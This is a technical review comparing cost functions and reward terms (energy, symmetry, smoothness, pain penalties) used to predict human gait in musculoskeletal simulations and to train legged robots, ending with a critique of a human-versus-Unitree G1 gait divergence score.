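More detailed models move their joints with simulated muscles, each with an activation between 0 and 1. *A PRISMA systematic review through time on predictive musculoskeletal simulations* (2025) reports that 73% of the papers that use optimisation mainly minimise effort or energy. The most common formula raises each activation to a power and adds up the results. High powers mostly penalise the hardest-working muscle, and so approximate fatigue. Low powers, with activations weighted by muscle volume, approximate total effort and produce straighter knees and harder landings.

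For a direct comparison of objectives, Veerkamp, Waterval and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating cost function criteria in predicting healthy gait*, used a model with 18 muscles that moves only forwards, backwards, up and down. Simulated reflexes control the muscles, and the computer searches for the best values of 98 numbers, most of them reflex strengths. The researchers minimised four quantities separately, each per metre travelled, and compared the gaits with those of ten healthy adults. The average $R^2$ covers ground forces, joint angles, torques, powers and muscle signals:

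| Quantity minimised | Walking speed | Average $R^2$ | What it matched best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolic cost of transport | 1.36 m/s | 0.49 | Joint angles |
| Squared muscle activation | 0.51 m/s | 0.37 | Size of joint powers |
| Head acceleration | 0.92 m/s | 0.51 | Ground forces and joint torques |
| Rate of change of ground force | 1.13 m/s | 0.56 | Pattern of joint powers |

The search penalised speeds below 0.5 metres per second, so the model that minimised muscle activation slowed to just above that threshold. Some of the differences in the table must therefore come from speed, as Veerkamp and colleagues acknowledge.

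Minimizing the cost of transport reproduced joint angles well, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 and a typical error of 1.5 times the standard deviation between people. It reproduced ground forces worst of the four objectives, with a typical error of 9.1 standard deviations and a sharp peak just after landing. The walk would seem fairly human to someone who compared only joint angles, even though the feet hit the floor hard.

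Veerkamp and colleagues then combined the objectives, adding one at a time and keeping the weight that gave the best match. They also added a penalty for pressing the knee against its limit. The average $R^2$ rose to 0.72, with most of the improvement in forces and torques. $R^2$ was 0.93 for ground forces but still 0.80 for joint angles, no better than with the cost of transport alone. Energy made up 60% of the combined score, although it ranked only third when used by itself.

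To find how closely the model could match human walking, the researchers also made it copy the human data directly. On the quantities it could copy, this version reached an $R^2$ of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for the combined objective. They describe the combined objective's result as close to the maximum, which is fair for the shape of the curves, but its typical error in size was nearly twice as large, at 2.15 standard deviations against 1.15 for the copying version.

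Zheng's master's thesis, *Verification of a 3D Predictive Gait Simulation Framework* (2026), repeated the comparison with a three-dimensional model and data from 29 adults. This time the cost of transport was the best single objective, with an average correlation of 0.67. All four objectives together reached 0.74, and direct copying reached 0.78. These correlations can't be compared with the earlier $R^2$ values, which are on a different scale. Seen from the side, the gait produced by all four objectives was very close to human, with correlations above 0.9 for the hip, knee and ankle angles. But seen from the front, the correlation for the sideways angle of the hip was −0.43, because the hip of the standing leg moved outwards where a person's moves inwards. The copying version had the same fault, so the cause is the model or its controller, and changing the objective would not have fixed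 it.

Both studies tuned the weights to people walking on level ground at a comfortable speed, then measured the match on the same data. Veerkamp and colleagues warn of overfitting and call for tests at other speeds and on slopes. *Benchmarking the predictive capability of human gait simulations* (2025) reports choosing its weights by trial and error at 1.3 metres per second. It says the resulting formula is unlikely to be what people minimise, partly because walking at one speed doesn't provide enough information to identify the true objective. The candidate terms are also correlated, so different mixtures can fit about equally well. *Rapid predictive simulations with complex musculoskeletal models* (2019) uses a rather different mixture of metabolic energy, muscle activity, joint acceleration, passive joint torque and arm effort.

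### Reinforcement learning without recordings

The reflex controllers in these studies already have much of the structure of human walking built in, such as separate settings for each phase of the stride. A neural network policy has no such structure and can find gaits that the reflexes cannot produce. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues tested whether plausible biological objectives are enough to make such a policy walk like a person in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations* (2023). The journal version, *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking* (2025), adds detail on the reward and on running.

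The reward at each moment is $r=r_{\text{vel}}-c_{\text{effort}}-c_{\text{pain}}$. The speed term $r_{\text{vel}}$ is 1 at or above 1.2 metres per second and $\exp[-(v-1.2)^2]$ below it. Walking at 1 metre per second therefore earns 0.96, and standing still earns 0.24. The penalties are

$$c_{\text{effort}}=\alpha\sum_m a_m^3+\frac{w_1}{M}\sum_m\left(u_m-u_m^{\text{prev}}\right)^2+w_2N_{\text{active}}$$

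$$c_{\text{pain}}=w_3\sum_i\tau_i^{\text{lim}}+w_4\max\!\left(0,\frac{F}{W}-1.2\right)$$

Here $a_m$ is the activation of muscle $m$, $u_m$ is the command it receives, $M$ is the number of muscles, and $N_{\text{active}}$ counts the muscles with an activation above 0.15. In the second formula, $\tau_i^{\text{lim}}$ is the torque with which joint $i$ presses against its limit, $F$ is the vertical force on the feet and $W$ is the body's weight. The weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ are 0.097, 1.579, 0.131 and 0.073. (Taken literally, one active muscle then costs more than full speed can earn, and falling over at once would pay better than walking. The program presumably scales that term in some way the formula omits.)

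The pain terms keep the model from saving muscle effort by bending the knee backwards against its limit and leaning on the locked joint. The limit on foot force applies only above 1.2 times body weight, so it barely affects normal walking.

The weight $\alpha$ on muscle effort changes during training. When Schumacher and colleagues made it large from the start, learning collapsed, probably because the policy learned to avoid the effort penalty by doing nothing before it learned to walk. Their program instead starts $\alpha$ at zero and raises it only after the policy has kept up a good speed for some time. If performance drops, the program lowers $\alpha$ again, and each recovery makes later changes smaller.

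No recorded motion enters the training, but human data do enter the design. The researchers chose $w_1$ to $w_4$ to maximise the "experimental match", the share of the stride for which the simulated hip, knee and ankle angles lie within one standard deviation of the human average. They then reported the most human-like policy saved at any point in ten training runs. The matches below are therefore the best that the method achieved, on the same measure that guided its design:

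| Model and controller | Muscles | Muscle effort | Match | Distance on uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar, reflexes | 18 | 0.041 | 0.68 | 2.5 m |
| Planar, learned | 18 | 0.013 | 0.67 | 10.4 m |
| Simpler 3D, learned | 22 | 0.015 | 0.73 | 5.6 m |
| Detailed 3D (H2190), learned | 90 | 0.017 | 0.50 | 10.6 m |
| Detailed 3D (MyoLeg), learned | 80 | 0.013 | 0.43 | not tested |

If people's joint angles are normally distributed at each moment of the stride, a randomly chosen person would lie within one standard deviation of the average 68% of the time, so 0.73 is a close match. By this measure, the two simpler models are about as close to the average as an ordinary person is, but the two detailed models are not.

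Muscle effort, the average cubed activation, is almost no help in telling which gait is more human. The planar policy and the MyoLeg policy have the same effort, 0.013, but their matches are 0.67 and 0.43. The reflex controller uses three times the effort of the learned policy on the same planar body, yet their matches are nearly identical. Schumacher and colleagues judge the reflex gait to be the more natural of the two.

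The models also depart from human walking in different ways. The feet of the two simpler models don't roll properly from heel to toe. The legs of the detailed models swing forward less passively than a person's, and the H2190 model bends its knees too little. MyoLeg sways from side to side, and its ground reaction force lacks the usual two peaks. It runs in a different simulator, with rigid rather than elastic tendons, which may explain some of its deviations. But its muscle geometry and foot contact also differ, and nobody varied these factors one at a time.

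Schumacher and colleagues tested economy most directly when they tried a metabolic energy cost and a cost of transport in the reward. These sometimes led to low muscle activity, but the joints moved less like human ones. They suspect that saving energy is too weak an incentive when the learning algorithm is so flexible. They give no figures for these trials, so the size of the difference is unclear. In the tests they did quantify, removing the effort penalties lowered the match with human gait, and removing the pain terms as well gave the worst gaits.

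In a separate test of maximum running speed, the researchers removed the effort penalties and rewarded speed alone. The models often crossed their legs, knocked them together and hopped. Adding a penalty for collisions between body parts stopped this.

### What people trade against energy

People's preferred walking speed, step frequency, step width and arm swing all keep metabolic energy use low. Researchers disagree about whether people minimise energy itself or save it as a by-product of something else, such as avoiding fatigue. *Humans trade off whole-body energy cost to avoid overburdening muscles while walking* (2022) concludes that people will use more energy in total to spare individual muscles. That would favour penalising high muscle activation over penalising total energy.

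The switch from walking to running is the best-studied case. On a treadmill that gradually speeds up, most studies find that people start to run about 5% below the speed at which running begins to use less energy than walking. *Why do we transition from walking to running?* (Abe, Fukuoka and Horiuchi, 2019) describes the competing view that activity in the lower leg muscles triggers the switch. Fast walking tires the small muscles at the front of the shin, and running relieves them.

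But the discrepancy between the preferred and energy-optimal walk–run transitions may come from the treadmill. *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* (2025) reports that the discrepancy raises energy cost by only 1 to 2%, depends on whether the belt is speeding up or slowing down, and does not appear overground. Two recent studies also support energy minimisation. *Energetic cost of locomotion closely aligns with the preferred uphill walk–run transition* (2026) found that the two transitions closely matched in 17 trained runners climbing at a constant 800 vertical metres per hour. *Overground gait transitions are not sharp but involve gradually changing walk–run mixtures* (2025) reports that people with a moderate amount of time to cover a distance walk part of it and run the rest, as energy minimisation predicts. On balance, the walk–run transition is weaker evidence against energy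 minimisation than it once seemed.

People also value arriving sooner, which energy per metre does not account for. *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking* (2023) needs both energy and time in its objective to predict how people speed up and slow down.

Stability is harder to isolate because a simulated walk on flat ground gains nothing from a margin of safety, whereas a person who trips may be hurt. The reflex controller of Schumacher and colleagues walked on level ground with a match of 0.68, but it typically fell within 2.5 metres on tiles tilted by up to 5 degrees. The learned policy on the same body had also trained only on flat ground, yet it usually crossed all ten metres. Neither the effort nor the match on level ground would have predicted this difference.

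### How much a low energy score can establish

For a given body at a fixed speed, energy use can reveal very wasteful gaits. A robot will use far more energy than it needs if it runs at a slow walking pace or stiffens every joint by driving opposing muscles or motors against each other. Economy also seems to matter in human walking, since it made up the largest share of the best combined objective in two-dimensional simulations.

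However, energy use alone can't distinguish the human gait from others that also use fairly little energy. Walking and running are about as different as two human gaits can be, but near the transition speed their energy use differs by only 1 or 2%. The choice of how to count braking work can change the estimate by far more than that. A policy could therefore have the lowest energy score in a comparison and still use the wrong gait for its speed, or land hard enough to hurt a person.

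## Training experiments that reward low energy, symmetry or smoothness

Researchers can test how a reward term affects gait by training the same body with and without the term, then measuring both gaits. They need several training runs for each condition, because different seeds can produce quite different gaits. They also need to measure something that the term doesn't reward. For example, an energy penalty should lower energy use, but it may not improve symmetry, smoothness or resemblance to human gait.

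### Symmetry terms

Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, combined an energy penalty with a symmetry term and a curriculum, a training schedule that starts easy and gets harder. Their program helped simulated characters to balance and move forwards, and gradually withdrew the help. The symmetry term is

$$L_{\text{sym}}=\sum_t\left\lVert \pi(s_t)-M_a\big(\pi(M_s(s_t))\big)\right\rVert^2$$

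where $\pi(s)$ is the list of motor commands in state $s$, $M_s$ swaps left and right in the state, and $M_a$ swaps them in the commands. If the policy always responds to a mirrored situation with the mirrored action, the term is 0.

Yu and colleagues added this term to the loss, the quantity the training algorithm reduces when it adjusts the network, rather than to the reward. The advantage, according to Abdolhosseini and colleagues, is that the algorithm can calculate directly how each change to the network affects the loss, whereas a symmetry index in the reward is available only after a stride or more, when it is hard to tell which commands produced it. By their account, the symmetry term roughly halved the training that Yu's characters needed when it was combined with the curriculum. Without the curriculum, it brought no significant improvement and made the humanoid worse.

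Abdolhosseini and colleagues then compared ordinary training with four ways of imposing symmetry, using five runs of each. The first adds a mirrored copy of every step of experience to the training data. The second is Yu's loss term. The third learns only half of the gait cycle and mirrors it for the other half, and the fourth builds the mirror rule into the network. The table gives the mismatch between left and right joint movements and the symmetry index for leg torque. Training used neither measure, and lower is better for both.

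| Training method | Planar walker | 3D humanoid | Cassie robot (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.06 / 4.0% | 2.16 / 6.4% | 0.49 / 9.3% |
| Mirrored data | 0.39 / 3.8% | 1.61 / 7.6% | 0.41 / 6.6% |
| Loss term | 0.33 / 2.6% | 0.19 / 4.5% | 0.31 / 15.7% |
| Mirrored half cycle | 0.57 / 3.8% | 0.30 / 2.6% | 0.17 / 4.5% |
| Mirrored network | 0.16 / 2.0% | 0.58 / 10.6% | 0.23 / 5.2% |

The joint mismatch fell in all twelve comparisons with ordinary training, and the torque index fell in nine. The loss term made Cassie's joint movements more symmetric, but its torque index rose by two-thirds. These results are fairly good evidence that the methods make movement more even, although the table does not show how much the five runs varied and contains no evidence on energy or smoothness. Abdolhosseini and colleagues thought the symmetric gaits looked more natural, but they call this view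 subjective.

Symmetry had no consistent effect on how fast the policies learned. On the 3D humanoid, ordinary training ended with a higher reward than any of the symmetric methods but produced the least symmetric joint movements.

Ding and colleagues put symmetry in the reward itself, for a four-legged Unitree Go2 that trots, bounds, half-bounds and gallops. Whenever the requested gait gives two legs the same timing, their joint angles $q$ should match, and the policy pays for any difference:

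$$R_{\text{mor}}=-0.15\left(1-e^{-5d}\right),\qquad d=\sum_{\text{pairs}}\;\sum_{\text{joints}}\left|q_{i}-q_{j}\right|$$

The penalty is 0.059 for a total difference of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and 0.149, almost the maximum, for a difference of 1 radian. Ding and colleagues say the term prevents limping, but it only compares legs that move in unison. In a trot, it compares each front leg with the diagonally opposite hind leg, but it doesn't compare the two diagonal pairs with each other. In a rotary gallop, all four legs have different timing, so the term is always 0. Other terms partly compensate by giving every leg the same duty factor.

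They also ran each leg's forward-walking cycle in reverse when the commanded speed was negative. This was meant to stop the robot from relying on some legs more than others when it changed direction. To test the two kinds of symmetry separately, they trained some policies without the joint-angle penalty and others without the reversal.

Ding and colleagues report that policies with the symmetry terms kept closer to the commanded speed, coordinated their feet better and had a lower cost of transport than policies without them. The improvement in coordination is partly a result of how they measured it, because their coordination score penalizes differences between the same pairs of legs as the symmetry terms. The lower cost of transport is more interesting because their reward has no energy term. Some of that reduction could still come from the difference in speed, since a policy that moves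 more slowly than commanded is likely to have a higher cost of transport for that reason alone.

### Energy terms

*Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) trains four-legged robots to move at a given speed while using little mechanical energy. It reports that natural-looking gaits emerged, with different gaits at different speeds.

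Choi and colleagues provide the best-controlled comparison, on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 powered joints. Their idea comes from passive dynamic walkers, which are simple machines that walk down a gentle slope without motors. Early in training, they tilt gravity forwards by 5 degrees, so that walking on a flat floor is like walking downhill. They also add to the ordinary reward a penalty of $5\times10^{-4}$ for each watt of positive joint power and a bonus of 0.3 whenever the robot moves forwards at between 0.05 and 1 metre per second. The tilt and both added terms then fade to zero, and the last 44% of training uses only normal gravity and the ordinary reward.

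They trained five seeds for each of five combinations and measured the cost of transport, counting driving and braking work:

| Added early in training | At 0.5 m/s | At 1 m/s | At 1.5 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.502 | 0.579 |
| Speed bonus | 0.451 | 0.449 | 0.486 | 0.558 |
| Speed bonus and work penalty | 0.426 | 0.422 | 0.455 | 0.510 |
| Speed bonus and tilted gravity | 0.440 | 0.439 | 0.477 | 0.534 |
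| All three | 0.416 | 0.405 | 0.436 | 0.491 |

The second and third rows differ only in the work penalty, which lowered the cost of transport by 5.5% at the slowest speed and 8.5% at the fastest. At 1 metre per second, driving work fell from 0.325 to 0.300, while braking work barely changed (0.124 to 0.122). The policy therefore didn't reduce the penalty by doing more of an unpenalized kind of work.

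The ordinary reward already had an energy term, but its weight was only $2\times10^{-5}$. At 1 metre per second, the driving and braking power at the ordinary policy's joints totals about 147 watts, so the term subtracts 0.003 from the reward, whereas perfect speed tracking adds 1. The new penalty subtracts about 0.05 for the same gait, some 18 times as much. When a paper lists energy among its reward terms, the weight of the term therefore matters more than its presence.

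The saving also lasted, even though the penalty had been gone for nearly half of the training when Choi and colleagues measured the gaits. The early penalty seems to have led the policy to a different way of walking, which later training refined but did not replace.

The measures that the penalty did not target barely changed. At 1 metre per second, the average speed error was 0.085 metres per second with ordinary training and 0.088 with all three aids. The stance-time ratio was already close to 1 in every main condition, so it had little room to improve. These five-seed experiments provide no evidence that saving energy made the gait smoother or more humanlike.

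### Energy and human recordings together

In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues trained the G1 to walk in any direction. They trained it with or without the full early-training programme, and with or without a discriminator trained on 127 human walking clips, using three seeds for each of the four combinations. The discriminator supplied a tenth of the reward throughout training. In the table, the joint shares are each joint's part of the positive work that the ankles, knees and hips do in swinging the legs forwards and backwards. The speed error, stuck trials and cost of transport were measured on forward commands, and the stance-time ratio on commands in several directions.

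| Measure | Ordinary | Early programme | Discriminator | Both | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport at matched speeds | 0.564 | 0.543 | 0.498 | 0.459 | – |
| Speed error (m/s) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.24 | – |
| Trials in which the robot got stuck | 0.02% | 0.07% | 16% | 4.6% | – |
| Stance-time ratio | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 | – |
| Stride time (s) | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.50 | – |
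| Ankle share | 5% | 5% | 11% | 11% | 40–50% |
| Knee share | 31% | 34% | 17% | 20% | 14–17% |
| Hip share | 64% | 61% | 72% | 68% | 40–50% |

The early programme alone reduced the cost of transport by 3.8%, and the discriminator, which does not measure energy, reduced it by 11.7%. Together they reduced it by 18.7%, more than the sum of the two. Choi and colleagues call this extra reduction suggestive because, with three seeds, it falls just short of statistical significance.

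In these runs, copying people saved more energy than a programme designed to save energy, but it was less reliable. With the discriminator alone, the robot got stuck in 16% of forward trials, though the figure varied a lot between seeds. Adding the early programme cut the rate to 4.6%. Choi and colleagues suggest that the speed bonus is responsible for the drop, because it withholds reward from a robot that stands still or moves the wrong way.

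Saving energy did not make the joints share the work as they do in people. Without the discriminator, the early programme left the ankle share almost unchanged and moved the knee share slightly further from the human range. The discriminator brought the knee close to that range and doubled the ankle share, but it moved the hip further away. It also gave the ankle a burst of power just before the foot left the ground, as in human walking. The push-off work was about ten times larger than before, yet the ankle's total share was still only around a quarter of a person's. (Tendon energy in the human figures makes the comparison approximate.)

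If the software detected the landings correctly, the ordinary policy moves in a rapid shuffle, which the energy and symmetry scores do not show. Its stride time of 0.31 seconds is an average over speeds from 0.5 to 1.4 metres per second. At the middle of that range, the robot covers about 30 centimetres per stride, so it takes steps of roughly 15 centimetres, more than six of them every second. A person at that speed takes fewer than two steps a second, and the robot's shorter legs would explain only a small part of the difference. Its feet still spend 63% of the stride on the ground, much as a walking person's do.

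The early programme lengthened stride time by only 10%, while the discriminator lengthened it by 50%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that cost of transport does not distinguish long strides from short, rapid ones at the same average speed.

Choi and colleagues ran one policy from each of the four groups on a physical G1. Among the policies trained with the discriminator, the early programme cut the forward cost of transport by 16.3%, but the researchers found the two gaits hard to tell apart by eye in a sequence of photographs. The discriminator visibly changed the robot's posture. This was an informal comparison of a few policies by the people who trained them, but it suggests that a sizeable change in energy use can leave the look of a gait almost unchanged.

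### Choosing a gait for energy, steadiness or smoothness

In the studies by Choi and by Ding, every policy had some penalty on abrupt commands or torques, and none of the comparisons isolates the effect of that penalty. Bellegarda and Ijspeert came closest to a controlled test of smoothness. They froze their 11-gait controller for a simulated four-legged Unitree Go1 and trained a second network to choose among the gaits. They trained one version of this network to minimise power, another to minimise body rotation, and a third to minimise joint acceleration.

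On a course with slopes, stairs, gaps and rubble, each selector beat the other two on the measure it minimised. Each also relied on a gait the others did not use, mainly on the flatter parts. The selector for power chose a lateral-sequence walk, in which each hind foot lands before the front foot on the same side. The selector for steadiness chose a trot, and the one for smoothness chose an amble.

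The experiment compares the three selectors only with each other, so it does not show that the other measures got worse than they would have been without a selector. Bellegarda and Ijspeert also describe one selector for each aim, so it is unclear how much the results vary between training runs. Because the selector could change only the order and timing of the legs, the result gives little evidence about how a smoothness penalty affects joint movements.

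The same study suggests that an energy penalty may not lead training to the most energy-efficient gait. Most controllers that learn on fairly flat ground settle on a trot, but a trot had the lowest cost of transport in only about a quarter of the combinations of speed and terrain. When Bellegarda and Ijspeert let a policy coordinate its legs freely under the same reward, it learned something like a gallop, which in most conditions used more energy than the best of the 11 prescribed gaits. They conclude that training can get stuck on a gait that is better than similar gaits but not the best overall.

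However, this is a weak test of energy minimisation, because their reward subtracts 0.1 for every 100 watts of mechanical power but adds 3 for perfect speed tracking. The studies also differ in that Fu and colleagues studied how gaits emerge, while Bellegarda and Ijspeert compared finished gaits over much harder ground.

### Failures and remedies

Penalizing effort early in training made learning collapse in simulations by Schumacher and colleagues, but a policy can also end up standing still under an ordinary reward. Abdolhosseini and colleagues trained a 3D humanoid to cross a series of stepping blocks. With ordinary training, it made no progress in any of the five runs. It often paused near the start without taking a step and still earned a relatively high reward. The policies trained with a symmetry method learned to take the steps.

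A work penalty can also produce a bad gait without stopping the robot. The one-legged gait in Choi's experiments appeared when the researchers combined the penalty with tilted gravity but left out the speed bonus. In other runs without the bonus, the robot walked at a substantially higher cost of transport, so the penalty, which was meant to save energy, made walking less efficient.

The shape of the speed reward may help to explain why the bonus was needed. The ordinary reward for matching a commanded speed is

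$$r_{\text{speed}}=e^{-(v^*-v)^2/0.25}$$

where $v^*$ is the commanded speed and $v$ the actual one. A robot that moves 0.1 metres per second too slowly loses only 0.04, less than the work penalty for an ordinary walk at 1 metre per second. If the command is itself only 0.1 metres per second, standing still loses the same 0.04. In the forward experiments, commands early in training ranged from 0 to 0.5 metres per second, so poor tracking was often cheap. The bonus adds 0.3 for any forward speed above 0.05, which makes stopping expensive without forcing the robot to match an exact speed before it can walk well.

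Some experiments penalize a specific fault directly, as Choi and colleagues did with backward hopping. That penalty also faded out, yet none of the finished policies had a flight phase in the tests. To address trembling at rest, the researchers doubled the penalty on changes in the motor commands whenever the robot was told to stand still.

These patches address faults the designer has noticed. The ordinary G1 policy had 14 reward terms, including penalties for joint acceleration, abrupt commands, twisted hips and raised arms. None of the terms referred to step length, and the policy still took very short steps.

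A constraint works differently from a penalty, because the policy cannot make up for breaking it by earning more elsewhere. Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues use one to keep two light robots running. The reward is 0 if the body leaves a permitted band, and otherwise it is

$$r=\left(1-\frac{\lVert\tau\dot q\rVert}{\lVert\tau_{\max}\dot q_{\max}\rVert}\right)\left(1-\frac{\lVert\tau\rVert}{\lVert\tau_{\max}\rVert}\right)$$

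where $\tau$ stands for the joint torques and $\dot q$ for the joint speeds. Nothing in the formula rewards movement, and a limp, motionless robot would score a perfect 1. What keeps the robot moving is the band, which surrounds the path of a point mass bouncing on a spring. The trial ends as soon as the robot's centre of mass strays too far from that path in height, sideways position or velocity. For the two-legged robot, whose hips are 35 centimetres high, one version of the band allows a height error of about 6.6 centimetres. Because the reward is never negative, the policy also has no reason to end a trial early.

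Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues report that every seed produced a periodic gait with coordinated limbs and a natural, spring-like motion of the centre of mass. The constraint largely guarantees the spring-like motion, so only the limb coordination is a finding about the reward. The designer must also decide in advance that the robot should bounce like a running animal.

Choi and colleagues cite ECO, a 2026 method for humanoid walking that sets explicit limits on energy-related quantities instead of including them in the reward. It enforces these limits with a Lagrangian method. Such methods generally increase the penalty on energy use while the policy exceeds its limit and reduce it once the policy is under. The designer then chooses a limit in physical units instead of a reward weight, but a limit that is too tight could still rule out every good gait.

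Curricula are also sensitive to their settings. With a gravity tilt of 8 degrees instead of 5, one of Choi's three seeds failed to learn, and the robots' joints did 37% more work per metre on average. The permanent 5-degree tilt that made the gait less symmetric at 0.5 metres per second also doubled the cost of transport at 2 metres per second.

The experiments show less clearly how strong a penalty has to be before it damages the gait. Abdolhosseini and colleagues found that Yu's symmetry term was not very sensitive to its weight. Choi and colleagues tested their work penalty at only one weight, and they note that they did not separate the effect of its size from that of leaving braking work unpenalized. A designer using the penalty on another robot would therefore have to choose the weight mostly by trial and error.

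## Measurements of humanoid robots already built

Researchers can read every joint torque and foot contact exactly from a simulation, but they have to estimate some of them on a physical robot. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (Feng et al., 2026) makes such estimates for a Unitree G1 humanoid and compares the robot with 22 people at 28 matched speeds. Its method, the Gait Divergence Analysis Framework (GDAF), combines several of the measures defined earlier into one score.

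The human data come from a public database. Each person walked on a treadmill for 30 seconds at every speed, while a motion capture system recorded the body and force plates measured the force of the ground on their feet. Software calculated the joint angles, then the joint torques needed to produce the movement under those forces. The G1 walked across a floor for at least 25 seconds at each speed, and its joint angles, speeds and estimated torques were recorded 200 times a second. Its maker, Unitree, had trained the controller with a mixture of reinforcement learning and imitation. Because the controller is proprietary, outsiders can't trace a fault in the gait to a particular term in the reward function.

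### Three comparisons and one score

The first part of GDAF is waveform similarity, $R$, the weighted average of angle, torque and power correlations described earlier.

The second part is left-right symmetry. For each of six pairs of leg joints, GDAF takes the largest and smallest angle on each side and computes

$$\text{SI}=\frac{2\left(\left|\theta_{\max}^{L}-\theta_{\max}^{R}\right|+\left|\theta_{\min}^{L}-\theta_{\min}^{R}\right|\right)}{h}$$

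where $h$ is the sum of the sizes of the four corresponding human angles. Dividing by human angles puts people and robot on one scale, but it favours a robot that moves little. Suppose a robot's knees bend by up to 20 and 10 degrees where a person's both bend by up to 60, and every knee straightens to 0. The ordinary symmetry index of the robot's knees is 0.67, and this version gives 0.17.

The third part is joint work. GDAF adds up the driving work $W^+$ and the braking work $W^-$ of each joint over a stride, and defines the work divergence between human ($H$) and robot ($R$) as

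$$d=\frac12\left(\frac{|W^+_H-W^+_R|}{|W^+_H|}+\frac{|W^-_H-W^-_R|}{|W^-_H|}\right)$$

averaged over all joints. A similar formula gives the work asymmetry $A$, the difference between the robot's left and right joints relative to human work. A joint that does no work at all has a divergence of 1, while one that does four times the human amount has a divergence of 3. An overactive joint can therefore raise the score without limit, but an idle one can't.

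The combined cost, for which lower is better, simplifies to

$$C=0.25\,\text{SI}+0.025\,A+0.25\,(1-R)+0.025\,d$$

The published values for two speeds give:

| Term | Value at 0.5 m/s | Adds to cost | Value at 1.5 m/s | Adds to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle asymmetry, SI | 0.83 | 0.207 | 0.68 | 0.169 |
| Work asymmetry, $A$ | 3.37 | 0.084 | 0.25 | 0.006 |
| Dissimilarity, $1-R$ | 0.57 | 0.142 | 0.41 | 0.104 |
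| Work divergence, $d$ | 3.08 | 0.077 | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| Combined cost | | 0.51 | | 0.29 |

Feng and colleagues set these weights by hand. They divide the two work terms by ten to offset what they call "disparate units", although none of the four terms has a unit. Without that division, the cost at 0.5 metres per second would be four times the cost at 1.5, instead of 1.7 times. The five speeds they tabulate would still rank in the same order.

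### Human angles, different work

The robot's hip and knee angles correlated above 0.8 with human angles at most speeds. Agreement was worse further down the leg, especially at the subtalar joint, which lies below the ankle and tilts the foot sideways. It was also worse for torque and power than for angles, so the combined similarity was only 0.42 to 0.59 at the tabulated speeds. At low speeds, the robot's ankle curve largely lost a peak that the human curve has at every speed.

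The G1's knee angle followed the human pattern, but its knee torque and power were much higher, and the knee did substantially more driving work than a person's at every speed. The ankle did much less driving work than a human ankle. People push off with the ankle at the end of stance, partly with energy stored in their tendons, whereas the G1's rigid ankle must produce the whole push with its motors. Feng and colleagues therefore attribute the ankle's differences to the motors, the foot and its contact with the ground, as well as to the controller.

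A permanent crouch may explain some of the extra knee torque. The G1 weighs 327 newtons, so if the knee of its supporting leg is 5 centimetres in front of the line of the ground reaction force, the knee motor needs about 16 newton-metres just to stop the leg from folding. The crouch would not lower the correlation of the knee angles. Choi and colleagues saw bent knees on their physical G1 with the two policies trained without human recordings.

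Their simulations also suggest which of these faults come from the robot's body. The ankle's share of the positive leg work stayed far below a person's under all four training methods, so changing the controller did not correct it. But training did change how the knee worked. Without human recordings, the knee added about 0.06 joules per kilogram to the body's energy over a stride. With them, it absorbed about 0.10, and a person's knee also mostly absorbs energy. The G1's build therefore doesn't force it to drive itself with its knees, at least in simulation. Training on recordings doesn't guarantee the human pattern, though, because Unitree's controller had also learned partly by imitation and still overworked the knee.

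### Is slow walking really the worst?

Feng and colleagues call slow walking a bottleneck, because the combined cost falls steadily as speed rises. They suggest that a slow robot has less momentum and must control its balance more precisely, and warn that tests at medium and high speeds alone may overestimate a controller. But the human asymmetry values also fall with speed. Putting those values into the formula, and assuming that people match themselves perfectly on the other two terms, gives a cost for human walking:

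| Speed (m/s) | SI, robot / people | $A$, robot / people | Cost, robot | Cost, people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 3.37 / 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.73 | 0.94 / 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.83 / 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 / 0.55 | 0.65 / 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 / 0.49 | 0.25 / 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

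As speed rises from 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second, the robot's cost drops by 0.22 and the human cost by 0.08, so more than a third of the robot's apparent improvement would also occur in people. After correcting for this, the slowest speed is still the worst, but the improvement is no longer steady.

The evidence for the bottleneck comes mostly from joint work. Feng and colleagues write that the gap between the robot and people is largest at low speed for asymmetry in both joint work and joint angles. Their figures support this for joint work, where the robot's asymmetry at 0.5 metres per second is eleven times the human value. For joint angles, however, the gap at that speed is 0.02, its smallest value.

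Even the work figures may exaggerate the problem, because GDAF divides by human work, and people's hips and ankles do less driving work when they walk slowly. Suppose a robot's left and right ankles differ by 0.05 joules per kilogram at every speed. If the human ankle does 0.02 joules per kilogram at a slow speed and 0.10 at a faster one, the asymmetry falls from 2.5 to 0.5 although the robot hasn't changed. This effect could explain the whole drop in $A$ between 0.5 and 0.75 metres per second only if human work increased about 3.6-fold over that interval. That seems unlikely, so slow walking is probably a real weakness of this controller.

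### Why healthy people score badly on symmetry

An average SI of 0.49 to 0.81 is strangely high for young, able-bodied adults. Siebers and colleagues, using a different formula, measured left-right differences of 7 to 12% of the range of motion in healthy walkers. Feng and colleagues themselves find that human hip bending and knee angles are almost perfectly symmetric. If those two pairs score about 0, the other four pairs must average about 1.2 at the slowest speed and 0.74 at 1.5 metres per second.

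One likely reason is that small angles inflate this index, as they do the ordinary one. For example, if both feet tilt between −3 and 3 degrees, but a badly placed marker shifts the readings for one foot to between 0 and 6, the index is 1.

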